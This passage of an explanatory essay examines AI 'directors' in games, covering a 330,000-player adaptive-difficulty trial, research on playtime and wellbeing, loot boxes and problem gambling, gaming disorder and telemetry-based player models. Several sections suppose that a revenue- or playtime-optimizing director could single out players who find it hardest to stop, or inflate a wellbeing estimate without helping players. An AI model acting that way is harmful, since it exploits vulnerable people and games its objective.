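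The hardest case for this view is a player who chose "no offers after eleven" on a calm afternoon and that night wants to cancel the limit to buy a booster. Both decisions are the player's own, so the studio could ask in advance which one should count. It could offer players who want firm limits a setting that applies tighter limits at once but delays looser ones until the next day. The player could then buy the booster that night only if they hadn't chosen this setting.

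## Does keeping players longer serve them?

Two kinds of research bear on whether players benefit from a director that keeps them playing. Game companies have run experiments in which a director changed the game for only some players, but they mostly recorded just play and spending. Psychologists have compared companies' records of play with players' reports about their lives, without changing the game.

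### A trial with 330,000 players

The most detailed experiment on helping players who seem about to leave took place in a free mobile puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*. The game's company designed and ran the trial, and *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyzes the results.

The game limits progress in two ways. Players have at most five lives, lose one with each failed attempt and get one back every 30 minutes. From level 40 onwards, they also reach a "gate" every 20 levels, where they must either wait five days or pay coins worth about a dollar. Coins also buy lives and boosters. Everyone starts with 70 coins and can buy more with real money. Fewer than half of new players open the game the day after installing it, and only 9 percent play on the 28th day.

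The company expected easier boards to reduce its income, and its records gave some support for this. Across the first 100 levels, players were more likely to spend money on the harder ones (a correlation of 0.55). But a larger share of players also quit at the harder levels (a correlation of 0.88).

Players entered the trial once they had passed level 20 and played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. The company randomly assigned about 42 percent of them to a director and left the rest with ordinary boards. Each midnight, the director counted each player's rounds over the past seven days and set the difficulty for the next 24 hours. For someone just under 20 rounds, it raised the chance of matching colours landing together by 20 percent and the chance of special pieces by 10 percent. For someone with five rounds or fewer, the increases were 100 and 45 percent. Players who returned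 to 20 rounds a week went back to ordinary boards.

The table compares the two groups on each player's first day in the trial, except for the return rates, which cover the following days.

| Outcome | Ordinary boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per player | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed per player | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Players who played the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
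| Players who played at least once in the next 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Players who played at least once in the next 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Rounds in which the player used a booster | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Coin payments to pass a gate, per 1,000 rounds by players at one | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Real-money payments to pass a gate, per 1,000 rounds by players at one | 1.05 | 1.24 |

All these differences are statistically significant. Players played more partly because they lost fewer lives and so could continue. But among players who still had lives, the share who started another round within ten minutes also rose, from 81.8 to 83.9 percent.

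Over 30 days, players with the director played about one more day and ten more rounds than the others, and reached level 44 instead of 42. Ascarza and colleagues put the overall gain in engagement at about 20 percent. The gain in EA's experiment was smaller, at up to 9 percent, but EA's director adjusted the game for everyone in its group, while this one helped only people who had been playing little.

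A 20 percent gain can still be a small amount of time. Rounds in this game last two minutes on average, so ten more rounds add about 20 minutes of play over a month.

### Why an easier game earned more

The company earned more even though players used fewer boosters per round. One reason is that they played more rounds and so had more chances to buy something. On the first day, the number of rounds in which someone spent real money rose by about a fifth, from 5.7 to 6.9 per thousand players, although the chance of spending in any one round did not change.

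Players were also more willing to pay at gates. In earlier records from the game, people who had passed many levels that day were more likely to pay at a gate than those who had passed few. Easier boards brought more players to a gate while they were doing well. The evidence on gates is weaker than the rest because easier boards also changed which players reached one, so the two groups at the gates may have differed in other ways.

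The extra income came to 7 or 8 cents per player over 30 days (the paper gives both figures). Ascarza and colleagues did not have the company's advertising accounts, so they assumed that players see one advertisement every five rounds and that a thousand advertisements earn $7. Ten extra rounds therefore bring two more advertisements, worth 1.4 cents, and purchases account for the rest.

The gains varied between players. Those who had spent money before level 20 brought in more than twice the average extra income, 94 percent of it from purchases. Players who had failed their current level many times increased their play more than average, but their spending rose no more than other players' did, except at gates. The tired player who has failed the same level twelve times would belong to this group only if they had played fewer than 20 rounds that week, so someone who had been playing every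 evening would have got no help.

### Nobody asked the players

Columbia Business School presents the trial as a win for both sides and says this kind of adjustment increases players' enjoyment. (It also says advertising revenue rose by 21 percent and purchase revenue by as much as 79 percent, but these figures are each source's share of the extra 8 cents.) But the trial measured only what players did in the game and what they paid for, not their enjoyment or wellbeing. Ascarza and colleagues treat a drop in play as a sign of less enjoyment, which assumes what defenders of engagement need to prove.

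The results fit two explanations. In the first, players who liked the game were stuck, easier boards helped them progress, and some gladly paid a dollar to continue. In the second, players who were tired of the game were starting to quit, a run of unearned wins drew them back, and the company then charged them to skip a wait it had created. Both explanations may be true of different players, and the company's records would look the same in either case.

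The company never tried easier boards on people who already play a lot, so the trial also doesn't show how the boards affect them. Ascarza and colleagues say future research should examine whether the help keeps players from improving, and how players behave when the normal difficulty returns.

The experiments at EA and Activision have much the same gap, and the *Nightingale* test had too few survey answers to fill it.

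### Hours played and how people feel

Research on games and wellbeing long relied on people's often inaccurate estimates of how much they play. Johannes and colleagues were among the first to use companies' records instead. In 2020 EA surveyed players of the shooter *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville*, and Nintendo invited players of the island game *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* to take the same survey. It asked how often players had felt good and bad emotions over the past two weeks. Differences in recorded playing time accounted for only about 16 percent of the differences in players' estimates of how long they had played.

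People who had played more felt slightly better. Ten more hours of play over the two weeks was associated with wellbeing 0.10 standard deviations higher in the shooter and 0.06 higher in *Animal Crossing*. Johannes and colleagues calculate that an *Animal Crossing* player would need about 80 more hours in two weeks, or almost six more a day, to reach half a standard deviation, a common threshold for an improvement people can feel. A lower threshold would still require about three and a half more hours a day.

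This was a single survey, so it can't show that playing improved anyone's mood. Happier people may play more, and people with higher incomes may be healthier and better able to afford a console. Only about 0.2 percent of the invited shooter players and 1.75 percent of the invited *Animal Crossing* players took part.

For *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022), seven publishers each provided records for one game and invited its players to complete three surveys two weeks apart. The surveys measured feelings on a 13-point scale and life satisfaction on an 11-point scale. The final sample had 38,935 active players, most of them from *Gran Turismo Sport* and *Animal Crossing*.

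An extra hour of play a day predicted an improvement of 0.03 points in how players felt over the next two weeks (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.16) and a fall of 0.04 points in their life satisfaction (−0.15 to 0.09). Both intervals include zero. Vuorre and colleagues estimate that an average player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice a difference in how they felt.

### What a cross-lagged model can show

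These estimates come from a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which compares people with themselves. It splits each person's playing time into their usual amount and the amount above or below it in a given fortnight, *p*. It splits wellbeing in the same way, into a usual level and a departure from it, *q*. It then predicts the next fortnight from the last one:

*q*ₜ = *a* *q*ₜ₋₁ + *b* *p*ₜ₋₁ + error

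*p*ₜ = *c* *p*ₜ₋₁ + *d* *q*ₜ₋₁ + error

The number *b* measures whether people who play more than usual then feel better or worse than usual, and *d* measures whether people who feel better than usual then play more. For feelings, *a* was 0.40 and *b* was 0.03. If a player spent an extra hour a day on the game in one fortnight and felt one point better than usual, the model predicts that they will feel 0.43 points better than usual in the next fortnight, with 0.40 carried over from the earlier mood and 0.03 from the extra play.

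Because the model compares people with themselves, lasting differences between people, such as personality or long-term income, can't easily produce a false result. Estimating *b* and *d* separately also helps distinguish the effect of play on mood from the effect of mood on play.

The model can't rule out causes that change from one fortnight to the next. Vuorre and colleagues give the example of free time, which may increase someone's play now and their wellbeing later. If playing more were slightly harmful, the benefit of free time could hide that harm.

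Ballou and colleagues ran simulations to test how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to mask a true effect in their study of Nintendo players. To hide an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for each extra daily hour of play, it would have to affect both playing time and wellbeing very strongly, which they think is unlikely. Smaller effects would be easier to hide, and most directors probably have small effects.

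A model built on two-week periods also misses effects that disappear after a night's sleep or take a year to build up.

The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. For every game in the 2022 study, at most 3 percent of the players invited by the publisher responded. For the racing game *The Crew 2*, 457 of about a million did. By the third survey, only about 11,000 people across the seven games were still responding. Those who dropped out had been less satisfied with their lives and had felt more pressure to play. Vuorre and colleagues therefore tested different assumptions about the missing answers, though nobody can check which is right. More play appeared to improve wellbeing if they assumed that people who dropped out felt worse than the model would predict, and to reduce it if they assumed those people felt better.

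Despite these limits, the study's results fit poorly with the idea that each extra hour of play noticeably harms or helps the average player. They are much weaker evidence against harms that affect only certain players or depend on how a game brings players back.

### Value matters more than hours

In the Nintendo study, Ballou and colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems. They recruited players through a research panel instead of the publisher, and had records for about 150 games instead of one. They decided in advance that an effect would matter if each extra daily hour of play changed wellbeing by at least 0.06 points on a five-point scale. People notice changes of about 0.3 points or more, and American adults have about five hours of leisure a day, so with a smaller effect, even spending all that leisure on games would not make a noticeable difference.

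Playing time did not clearly predict wellbeing on any of the study's four measures, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out an effect of 0.06. For general wellbeing, the estimate was 0.08 points, with a 99 percent interval from −0.02 to 0.18. The 703 players averaged only 1.4 hours a week on Nintendo's own games, and about half had not played any in the two weeks before the survey. They may have been playing a lot on other devices.

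Players who thought gaming had a better effect on other parts of their lives, such as work, friendships and daily routines, did report higher wellbeing. Each extra point in their rating of this effect, on a seven-point scale, went with about 0.24 points more wellbeing, however much they played. Games that fit well into people's lives may make those lives better, or unhappy people may judge everything they do more harshly, including their gaming. Ballou and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they surveyed people only once and had not validated the questionnaire.

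Vuorre and colleagues also found signs that the reasons for playing matter more than the hours. People later reported better feelings and greater life satisfaction when they had enjoyed playing for its own sake more than usual, and lower levels of both when they had felt more pressure to play. A one-point change in either kind of motivation predicted a change of 0.09 to 0.18 points in these outcomes. Only the link between enjoyment and life satisfaction is clear, because the intervals for the other three links include zero.

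### Following players from game to game

Most people play on several devices, so records from a single game miss everything they play elsewhere. *Open Play*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, describes a public dataset that covers much more. It combines records from Nintendo Switch, Xbox, Steam and phones with surveys of nearly 2,000 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom over 12 weeks. The records cover 1.5 million hours of play across more than 10,000 games. It has no PlayStation records, and participants skipped 41 percent of the fortnightly surveys and 58 percent of the daily ones.

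*All BANG, little buck* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to test an assumption behind the case for engagement, that people return sooner to a game after a good session. Each day for 30 days, 555 American players rated how much autonomy, competence and connection they had felt in their latest gaming session, and the researchers checked whether they played in the next 24 hours.

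On days when games had satisfied these needs more than usual, people also felt more satisfied with their day as a whole, but they were hardly more likely to play again. People played again within a day of around half of the surveys, and a session that was one point better on a seven-point scale raised that chance by only about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The result was the same for the next six or twelve hours, and for minutes played.

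The same paper analyzes 101,602 sessions by 8,969 players of *PowerWash Simulator*, a cleaning game that asked players how they felt as they played. A rise from the bottom of a ten-point scale to the top predicted a session about six minutes longer and a return about four hours sooner. The estimate for session length could easily be due to chance, and players' ratings normally varied by less than a point.

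This weakens the argument that a return visit shows the last session was good. Habit, free time and a friend's invitation may affect when someone plays next more than the quality of the last session does. A defender of engagement can reply that these are day-to-day differences, and that over a year people may still abandon games that give them little. Satisfying psychological needs is also only one way for a game to be worth playing. But a director that learns from who logs in tomorrow is learning from the kind of behaviour that had little to do with how satisfying the session was.

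*Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults*, a May 2026 draft by Földes, examined play between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. among 1,578 of the participants. For each extra ten minutes of late-night play a day, the chance of reporting bad sleep was about 0.9 percentage points higher. Sleep duration, daytime sleepiness and wellbeing hardly differed. For an extra 36 minutes of late-night play a day, the analysis ruled out a difference in sleep duration of more than seven minutes a night.

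People who play late may find it harder to wind down, or may blame a bad night on the game. They may also get up later to make up the lost time, which would explain why they sleep just as long. Players with work in the morning couldn't do that, so they would lose sleep. The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and because it was observational, it can't show that late play caused the bad sleep.

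### Why the averages don't clear a director

Suppose a director changes both how long people play and what happens while they do. The total change in a player's wellbeing is then roughly

Δ*W* = *b* Δ*h* + Δ*m*,

where Δ*h* is the change in hours played per day, *b* is the effect of each extra hour, and Δ*m* is the effect of everything else the director changed, such as how often players win or how much pressure they feel to return. The studies that link records of play to wellbeing try to estimate *b*. They contain no information about Δ*m*, because nobody compared the same game with and without a director. Even *Open Play* records which game someone played and for how long, but not what happened in it.

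In the puzzle-game trial, the first part of the sum is close to zero. Twenty more minutes a month is about 40 seconds a day, or 0.011 hours. Multiplying this by the interval that Vuorre and colleagues found for feelings gives a change between −0.001 and +0.002 points on a 13-point scale. Even if *b* were ten times larger for this game, the average player wouldn't notice the change. Whether the director was good for its average player therefore depends almost entirely on Δ*m*, which the company did not measure.

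Two directors that each added 20 minutes of play would look the same in a study of hours played, even if one did it by helping people past a level and the other by threatening to delete a reward.

Playing longer can also seriously harm a few people even if its average effect is near zero, especially if a director learns to keep those who find it hardest to stop.

In the best available evidence, playing longer has little or no effect on the average player's wellbeing, so critics can't count extra hours as harm in themselves, and studios can't count them as a benefit. If hours played have almost no connection with wellbeing, a studio can learn almost nothing from a rise in hours about whether its players are better off.

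Defenders of engagement can also reasonably argue that this standard is too demanding for entertainment. A good film probably doesn't change anyone's life satisfaction two weeks later, but it is still worth seeing, and the same may be true of an evening with a puzzle game. That argument supports asking people whether they enjoyed the evening, which none of the large company trials did.

### The experiment that is missing

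A study that could settle the question would randomly assign players to different directors and then ask them about their lives. It would need at least three groups:

- players who get the ordinary game;
- players whose director keeps them by making levels easier when they are stuck;
- players whose director keeps them with rewards that expire, adjusted so that it adds about as much play as the easier levels do.

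If both directors added the same amount of play but one left people worse off, the researchers would know that the method was responsible, not the extra playing time. They should also agree in advance on how large a difference would matter, and run the study for several months so that any sudden rise in quitting has time to appear.

The researchers should recruit people for the surveys before assigning them to a group, so that the director can't influence who agrees to take part. They must also keep surveying people who quit the game. A director that works will retain some players who would otherwise have left, and these may be less happy with the game than the rest, so comparing only the people still playing could make a good director look bad. It could also make a bad director look good, if the people it upset most have left.

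The surveys should ask people straight after a session whether they enjoyed it, and the next morning whether they were glad they had played and how they slept. Every few weeks, they should ask about wellbeing and how well gaming fits into the rest of life. The researchers would also need to know what the extra play replaced, since taking twenty minutes from sleep is different from taking them from another game. Records from several platforms and the time diaries used in *Open Play* could help, and Ballou and colleagues call for experiments that use such records to see what people switch to.

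If players with an AI director played more, enjoyed their sessions at least as much, were just as glad the next morning that they had played, and slept and felt no worse, that would strongly support optimizing engagement by that method. If they played more but were less often glad they had, the extra hours would be a poor guide to what the game was worth to them.

EA has done each half of this study separately. In the experiment it published in 2017, it randomly assigned players to a director. Three years later, it surveyed players and matched their answers to their records for Johannes and colleagues. It has not published a study that combines the two with the same players.

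## Loot boxes, compulsive play and the players most at risk

A director can leave its average player no worse off while badly harming a few. Suppose a studio switches on a new director for 1,000 players and tracks their wellbeing on the five-point scale from the Nintendo study, where people notice changes of about 0.3 points. Thirty players lose 1.5 points each, and the other 970 gain 0.0464 points each. The average change is

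(30 × (−1.5) + 970 × 0.0464) / 1,000 ≈ 0.

None of the 970 would notice their gain, while each of the 30 would lose five times the smallest amount that people notice. A sample of 703 players, the size of the Nintendo study's, would include about 21 people like the 30, or fewer if such people tended to ignore questionnaires.

People who lose control of their spending or playtime are the most likely to be among the thirty. If they also spend or play more than other players, a director that optimizes for spending or playtime has an incentive to target them.

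### What a 1 percent item costs

A loot box has a fixed price but random contents. Psychologists call this kind of reward variable because it comes after an unpredictable number of tries, as on a slot machine. Any box might be the lucky one, so a run of failures gives the buyer no signal to stop. Players can also open boxes in quick succession. Meschik, Hammer and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy spenders in digital games*, note that gambling researchers consider the rate of such events one of the strongest predictors of addictive behaviour.

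Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1 percent chance of containing a particular sword. A player who keeps buying until the sword appears will need 1/0.01 = 100 boxes on average, which cost $200. Half of buyers will have the sword by the 69th box, after spending $138 or less, but 37 percent still won't have it after 100 boxes, and 5 percent won't have it after 300 boxes and $600. Earlier failures don't improve the odds, so someone who has opened 100 boxes without finding the sword can still expect to spend another $200.

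Many games limit this by guaranteeing the item after a fixed number of tries. If the 100th box always contains the sword, the expected number of boxes falls to

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 63.4,

because each term is the chance that the player needs one more box. The expected cost is now about $127, and nobody pays more than $200.

The guarantee protects the unluckiest buyers but gives them a reason to keep buying. After 80 failures, a player without a guarantee would pay another $200 on average, while a player with one would pay about $36, and never more than $40. Someone who would have refused to pay $127 for a sword may well pay $36 after already spending $160. If the count resets when an event ends, a player who stops also loses their progress toward the guarantee. A director with access to the count could identify when an offer is hardest to refuse.

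### Loot boxes and problem gambling

The best-established finding about loot boxes is that people with gambling problems spend more on them. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 players and found that spending rose with the severity of their gambling problems. The link was stronger for loot boxes than for other in-game purchases. A follow-up survey, *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019), asked 1,172 people what they had spent in the past month.

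| Gambling status | People | Average spending on loot boxes | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 596 | $11.14 | $4.19 to $18.09 |
| Low risk | 313 | $21.87 | $7.10 to $36.64 |
| Moderate risk | 56 | $27.55 | $1.64 to $53.46 |
| Problem gambler | 207 | $38.24 | $16.66 to $59.82 |

Problem gamblers were 18 percent of the respondents and, by these averages, accounted for about 35 percent of the spending. But surveys of whole populations find a far lower rate of problem gambling, so these figures can't show how much of a game's income comes from problem gamblers.

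The link may be stronger in teenagers. *Adolescents and loot boxes* (2019) surveyed 1,155 people aged 16 to 18. Those who had paid for loot boxes in the past month scored more than twice as high for gambling problems as those who hadn't. The relationship accounted for about 12 percent of the variation between respondents, compared with about 5 percent in each of the two larger surveys.

*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of the earlier surveys that found a correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling, about as strong as the correlation between problem gambling and alcohol dependence. Loot box spending accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in problem gambling (0.26² ≈ 0.07), so it is a poor way to tell whether a particular person has a gambling problem.

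There is less evidence on gacha games, in which players draw characters or equipment by lottery. *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly grouped these games with loot boxes or studied only adults.

### Do loot boxes create gamblers or attract them?

*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* sets out three explanations for the correlation between loot box spending and problem gambling. Loot boxes may cause gambling problems, they may attract people who already have them, or people with gambling problems may overspend on everything in a game. The study found that after the online battle game *Heroes of the Storm* stopped using loot boxes, problem gamblers spent less in the game, and those with the most severe problems cut their spending the most.

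This counts against the third explanation, since people who overspend on everything could have bought other things instead. It fits the idea that loot boxes attract problem gamblers. But in one analysis, the drop among problem gamblers was no longer statistically significant after the study corrected for the number of tests.

To find out whether loot boxes lead to gambling, Palmer and colleagues followed players aged 19 to 25 in British Columbia for six months. Of the 83 who said at the start that they did not currently gamble, 54 answered again, and 7 of those had taken up gambling. Each doubling of earlier loot box spending multiplied the odds of taking up gambling by 1.31, but with only seven cases, chance could easily explain the result (*p* = .12). Loot box spending did predict how much people later spent on gambling (*p* = .005). Spending on items sold directly did not, once the analysis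 took loot boxes into account.

Palmer and colleagues then ran a Bayesian analysis, which uses new data to update an estimate based on earlier evidence. Their starting estimate came from a larger study by two of the same researchers, and the combined evidence moderately favoured a link between loot box spending and taking up gambling. This is a reasonable way to use a small sample, but it isn't independent confirmation. Of the 83 participants, 35 had gambled before, so some of the seven may have been returning to it. The people who dropped out had typically spent twice as much on loot boxes as those who stayed, so the study lost many of the people who were most important to follow.

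In a 2025 review, *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, all five studies that followed adolescents found that early exposure to in-game purchases or gambling advertising predicted later gambling problems. Among adults, two studies found a path from gaming to gambling and two did not. Two studies also tested the opposite path, from gambling to gaming, and neither found it.

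The fact that some players buy loot boxes before they gamble is weaker evidence of causation than it seems. Games will sell loot boxes to a 14-year-old who is too young to buy a lottery ticket, so a teenager who likes risk may buy loot boxes first and gamble later even if the boxes have no effect. *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems* (2022) avoids this problem with an experiment, which found that brief exposure to such rewards did not make people take more risks afterwards. However, a single session can't reproduce years of buying loot boxes.

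So far, there is fairly good evidence that loot boxes attract people with gambling problems, and weaker evidence that they cause those problems. Attraction alone creates a danger when a director optimizes revenue, because if problem gamblers respond more strongly to an offer, it will earn more from them whether or not games contributed to their gambling.

### What children in the UK spend

In 2022 the UK government concluded that research had established an association between loot boxes and gambling-related harm, but not a causal one. It later commissioned research on whether the industry's own protections worked. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published the results alongside its December 2026 plan and concluded that the protections had not been fully effective.

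Researchers surveyed 2,331 parents and 2,493 pupils aged 11 to 17. According to Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026), the headline figure of 45 percent represents 1,127 pupils who had spent money in the past year on loot boxes, other random rewards or premium currency. Premium currency also buys items that don't involve chance, so the share who paid for loot boxes could be lower. According to the full report, the school survey used a convenience sample, meaning the researchers used schools they could reach, so the result may not hold for the whole country.

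Among pupils who had spent money, 78 percent used their own. About a third of parents had never heard of loot boxes or the currency used to buy them, although 84 percent knew of some way to require an adult's approval for purchases. PUBLIC's *Lootboxes* (2026), a summary by the company that ran the research, reports that far fewer parents said their children bought such things than children said they bought them. Many parents bought loot boxes or related items for their children, but considerably fewer had agreed a spending limit with them.

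The researchers also played 20 popular games for two hours each and found paid loot boxes in 13 of them. Of the eight mobile games in that group, only two disclosed odds for every box they found. Most games gave odds for a tier, such as "Legendary", rather than for each item. If a game truthfully advertises a 1 percent chance for a tier that contains 20 equally likely items, the chance of getting one particular item is 1 in 2,000. At $2 a box, that item has an expected cost of $4,000.

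The surveys show that many children buy these products and that many parents don't know it, but not how many children are harmed. The 45 percent figure counts a pupil who spent £5 of birthday money the same as one who spent £500.

### The heaviest spenders

Meschik and colleagues surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had spent money in games in the past year. The top 10 percent of those buyers, 85 pupils who had each spent at least €400, accounted for 61 percent of the spending. They averaged about €1,005 a year, or €84 a month, while the typical buyer had €50 a month to spend on everything. The top spenders' families were no richer than those of other buyers.

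Of these 85 pupils, 12 (14 percent) met the survey's threshold for gaming disorder, compared with 4 percent of the lighter spenders. Among pupils who had gambled, heavy spenders also scored higher for gambling problems than lighter spenders.

| Group | Share of buyers | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils above the threshold for gaming disorder | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| Pupils above the threshold for gambling disorder | 3.9% | 14.7% |

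Pupils with gaming disorder spent about twice their proportionate share, and those with gambling disorder nearly four times theirs. The two groups may overlap, so their shares shouldn't be added together. The gambling figure is based on only 32 pupils and a questionnaire that had not been validated in German. One pupil reported spending €12,000, almost 9 percent of all the spending in the survey. If that pupil was in the gambling group, that one report accounts for more than half of the group's total.

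The survey covered all in-game purchases, not just loot boxes, so banning loot boxes alone might leave much of this spending in place. Of the 85 heaviest spenders, 73 did not meet the threshold for gaming disorder. Some probably saved up for a hobby they love, as other teenagers do for concert tickets. A director should not treat heavy spending as a sign of illness, which would insult many of these players, or as a sign of satisfaction, which would fail the rest.

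### When play becomes a disorder

The World Health Organization (WHO) added gaming disorder to its classification of diseases in 2019. The diagnosis requires a pattern of play in which:

- the person has lost control over when, how long or how often they play;
- gaming takes priority over other interests and daily activities;
- the person continues or plays more despite harm.

The pattern must also seriously impair the person's family life, friendships, work, education or another important area. It normally has to last at least a year. Long hours alone don't qualify, so telemetry isn't enough for a diagnosis.

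Geudens, Bradt and colleagues (2026), in *Gambling-like gaming, offline leisure, and help-seeking in problematic gaming among Flemish adolescents*, cite meta-analyses that put problematic gaming at about 3 percent of the general population. In their own annual surveys of Belgian secondary pupils who played games, the share was 1.5 to 1.9 percent.

Estimates vary partly because some tests are stricter than others. To meet the Belgian test, pupils had to score above separate cut-offs for symptoms, negative consequences and the whole questionnaire, and report that gaming had caused problems for long periods or almost daily. The Austrian test had four questions and a single cut-off, which 5.3 percent of pupils who had spent money in games exceeded. The Austrian figure excludes pupils who had not spent money, so the two percentages describe different populations. Both come from questionnaires,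 whereas a diagnosis requires a clinician to judge how badly gaming has harmed someone's life.

None of the Belgian pupils who took part in all three surveys exceeded the threshold every time. This suggests that problems often pass, though the pupils Geudens and colleagues could follow were more likely than the original group to attend academic schools. If a director flags someone as at risk, that flag should expire unless new evidence supports it. Asking players to identify themselves would miss many of those in trouble. By the third survey, 53 percent of the pupils knew where to get help with gaming, and 3.5 percent had sought it. Pupils with more symptoms at the start were no more likely to have sought help.

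Researchers also dispute whether gaming is the right thing to diagnose. Sas, Krack and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback to the European Commission’s Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment*, argue that gaming disorder often develops when people with an existing mental illness use games to cope. On this view, treating the game as the cause overlooks the illness, and calling a design "addictive" invites overly broad bans. Defenders of the diagnosis can reply that someone who drinks because of depression may still need help with drinking. A director can do damage whichever condition came first, because someone who plays to escape depression may be especially easy to keep online at 3 a.m.

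The evidence that design features cause the disorder is limited. *Loot box engagement* (Montiel, Basterra-González et al., 2022) reviewed eight studies of loot boxes and problematic gaming, six of which found a positive link. Geudens and colleagues followed pupils over time and found that those who used more gambling-like features, such as loot boxes and prize wheels, had more symptoms a year later than their earlier symptoms would predict. The effect did not appear after two years, and ordinary in-game purchases did not independently predict a change in symptoms.

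Playing time may be more a symptom of gaming disorder than a cause. *The Reciprocal Relationships Among Impulsivity, Self-Control, Gaming Time, and Internet Gaming Disorder* (2026) surveyed 2,238 Chinese adolescents twice. Those with more symptoms of disorder went on to play more, but those who played more did not go on to develop more symptoms. If that is right, a director that optimizes for playing time would count a player's worsening disorder as an improvement in engagement.

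### What happened when China limited hours

In late 2019, China tried to curb excessive play by limiting people under 18 to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, examined records of more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the change. They found no credible sign that heavy play became less common. An account was slightly more likely to show heavy play in a given week after the change, by a factor of 1.14.

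The records did not identify players' ages, so a fall in children's play could have been hidden by the much larger volume of adult play. They also came from only part of the industry, and the study did not cover China's stricter 2021 limits. Some companies may not have enforced the rule, and children may have borrowed adults' accounts or moved to other games. The study is therefore good evidence that announcing a limit did not visibly reduce heavy play, but only weak evidence of how stopping at 90 minutes would affect a child.

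A limit inside a director would be easier to enforce in one game, because the software could stop giving the player reasons to continue. But the player could still open another game. The limit would also apply equally to a child with gaming disorder and a child happily playing for hours on a rainy Sunday.

### Would a director seek these players out?

Suppose a director tries a bonus that expires at midnight on 1,000 players. For 970 of them, the bonus adds 0.1 hours of play a week, and for the 30 who find it hardest to stop, it adds 10 hours. The total is

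970 × 0.1 + 30 × 10 = 97 + 300 = 397 hours.

The thirty players account for 76 percent of the gain. A director that treats everyone alike would keep the bonus because it adds an average of almost 0.4 hours per player. One that adapts to each player could show the bonus mainly to people like the thirty, since other players hardly respond, even if nothing in its code referred to addiction.

No direct public evidence shows that a commercial game's adaptive offers or difficulty settings target vulnerable players. Meschik and colleagues point to patents for systems that change loot box odds or adjust prices based on a player's past spending, but they say it is difficult to verify whether such methods are used. In the puzzle-game trial, a disproportionate share of the extra income came from people who had already spent money, but the company didn't measure whether any of them had trouble controlling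 their spending.

This lack of evidence shouldn't be very reassuring, because outsiders have had little chance to look. Sas and colleagues explain that personalization usually happens inside a company's systems, where neither players nor researchers can see it. Assuming the worst would also be unjustified, because a studio's director may adjust only the difficulty, or the studio may exclude its heaviest spenders from special offers.

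Critics who think the harm is overstated have several good points. Most people who buy loot boxes don't have a gambling problem. In the Austrian data, pupils with gaming disorder account for about a tenth of spending, so the business doesn't appear to depend on them. In interviews that GambleAware published, regular buyers in the UK also gave ordinary motives, including status, group experiences and wanting to play better, many of which applied equally to items without a random element. Sas and colleagues, whose working group includes people from the games industry, want regulators to act only on evidence that links a specific feature to a specific effect on behaviour.

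These points are strong against the claim that loot boxes harm most buyers, but weaker against the worry about an AI director, which requires only that a few players respond much more than the rest. A company can manage without a tenth of its income, but software built to maximize income will keep taking in that tenth unless someone sets a limit.

Game companies know which offers, prices, odds and difficulty settings each player received, and researchers have questionnaires that identify gambling problems and gaming disorder. With players' consent, the two could combine their records to find out whether, among people with similar histories of play and spending, those who scored higher on the questionnaires received more offers, worse odds or harder levels.

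Even that would show only who received what. To measure harm, a company would have to turn off adaptive offers for a random group of players, and researchers would have to ask both groups about debts, sleep and regretted purchases. If 3 percent of players are at risk, each group would need 10,000 respondents to include 300 at-risk players. A study of teenagers would have to continue until after they reach the legal gambling age.

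Some games, including *Brawl Stars* and *Overwatch 2*, have dropped paid loot boxes, which makes a simpler test possible. Their publishers could compare the heaviest buyers' spending before and after the change. If it fell sharply and stayed down, chance was probably a large part of what those players were paying for. If those players spent the money on other items instead, the publishers could examine the offers next.

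## Can a director measure wellbeing well enough to pursue it?

A director needs an estimate of how each player is doing, whether it aims to protect the most vulnerable players or to make the game better for everyone. It can base that estimate on how they play, their answers to questions, or signals such as heart rate. Researchers usually test such a player model by training it on some people's data and checking its predictions for others. A model that passes this test can still be a bad objective, because a director optimizing the estimate will raise it however it can, including in ways that don't help the player.

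### Reading players from what they do

Telemetry requires no effort from players. *Your Gameplay Says It All* (Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues, 2019) used it to predict need satisfaction in Ubisoft's online shooter *Tom Clancy's The Division*. The study had 298 players' answers to a single questionnaire and records of the missions they had finished, the levels they had reached and the time they had spent in groups.

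People use rating scales differently, so the program learned from rankings instead of raw scores. Suppose Ana reports feeling more competent than Ben, and has finished 40 missions to his 25. The program subtracts Ben's figures from Ana's and labels the result (+15 missions, and so on) "higher", then does the reverse and labels that result "lower". Comparing every pair this way produced at least 39,000 training examples for each need from fewer than 300 players. The method, called preference learning, also works on two stretches of one person's play if somebody says which was better.

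Given two players who were not in its training data, the program picked the one with the higher score about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper's headline figures of 92 to 94 percent come from the most favourable splits of the data. The test left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which are the hardest to rank.

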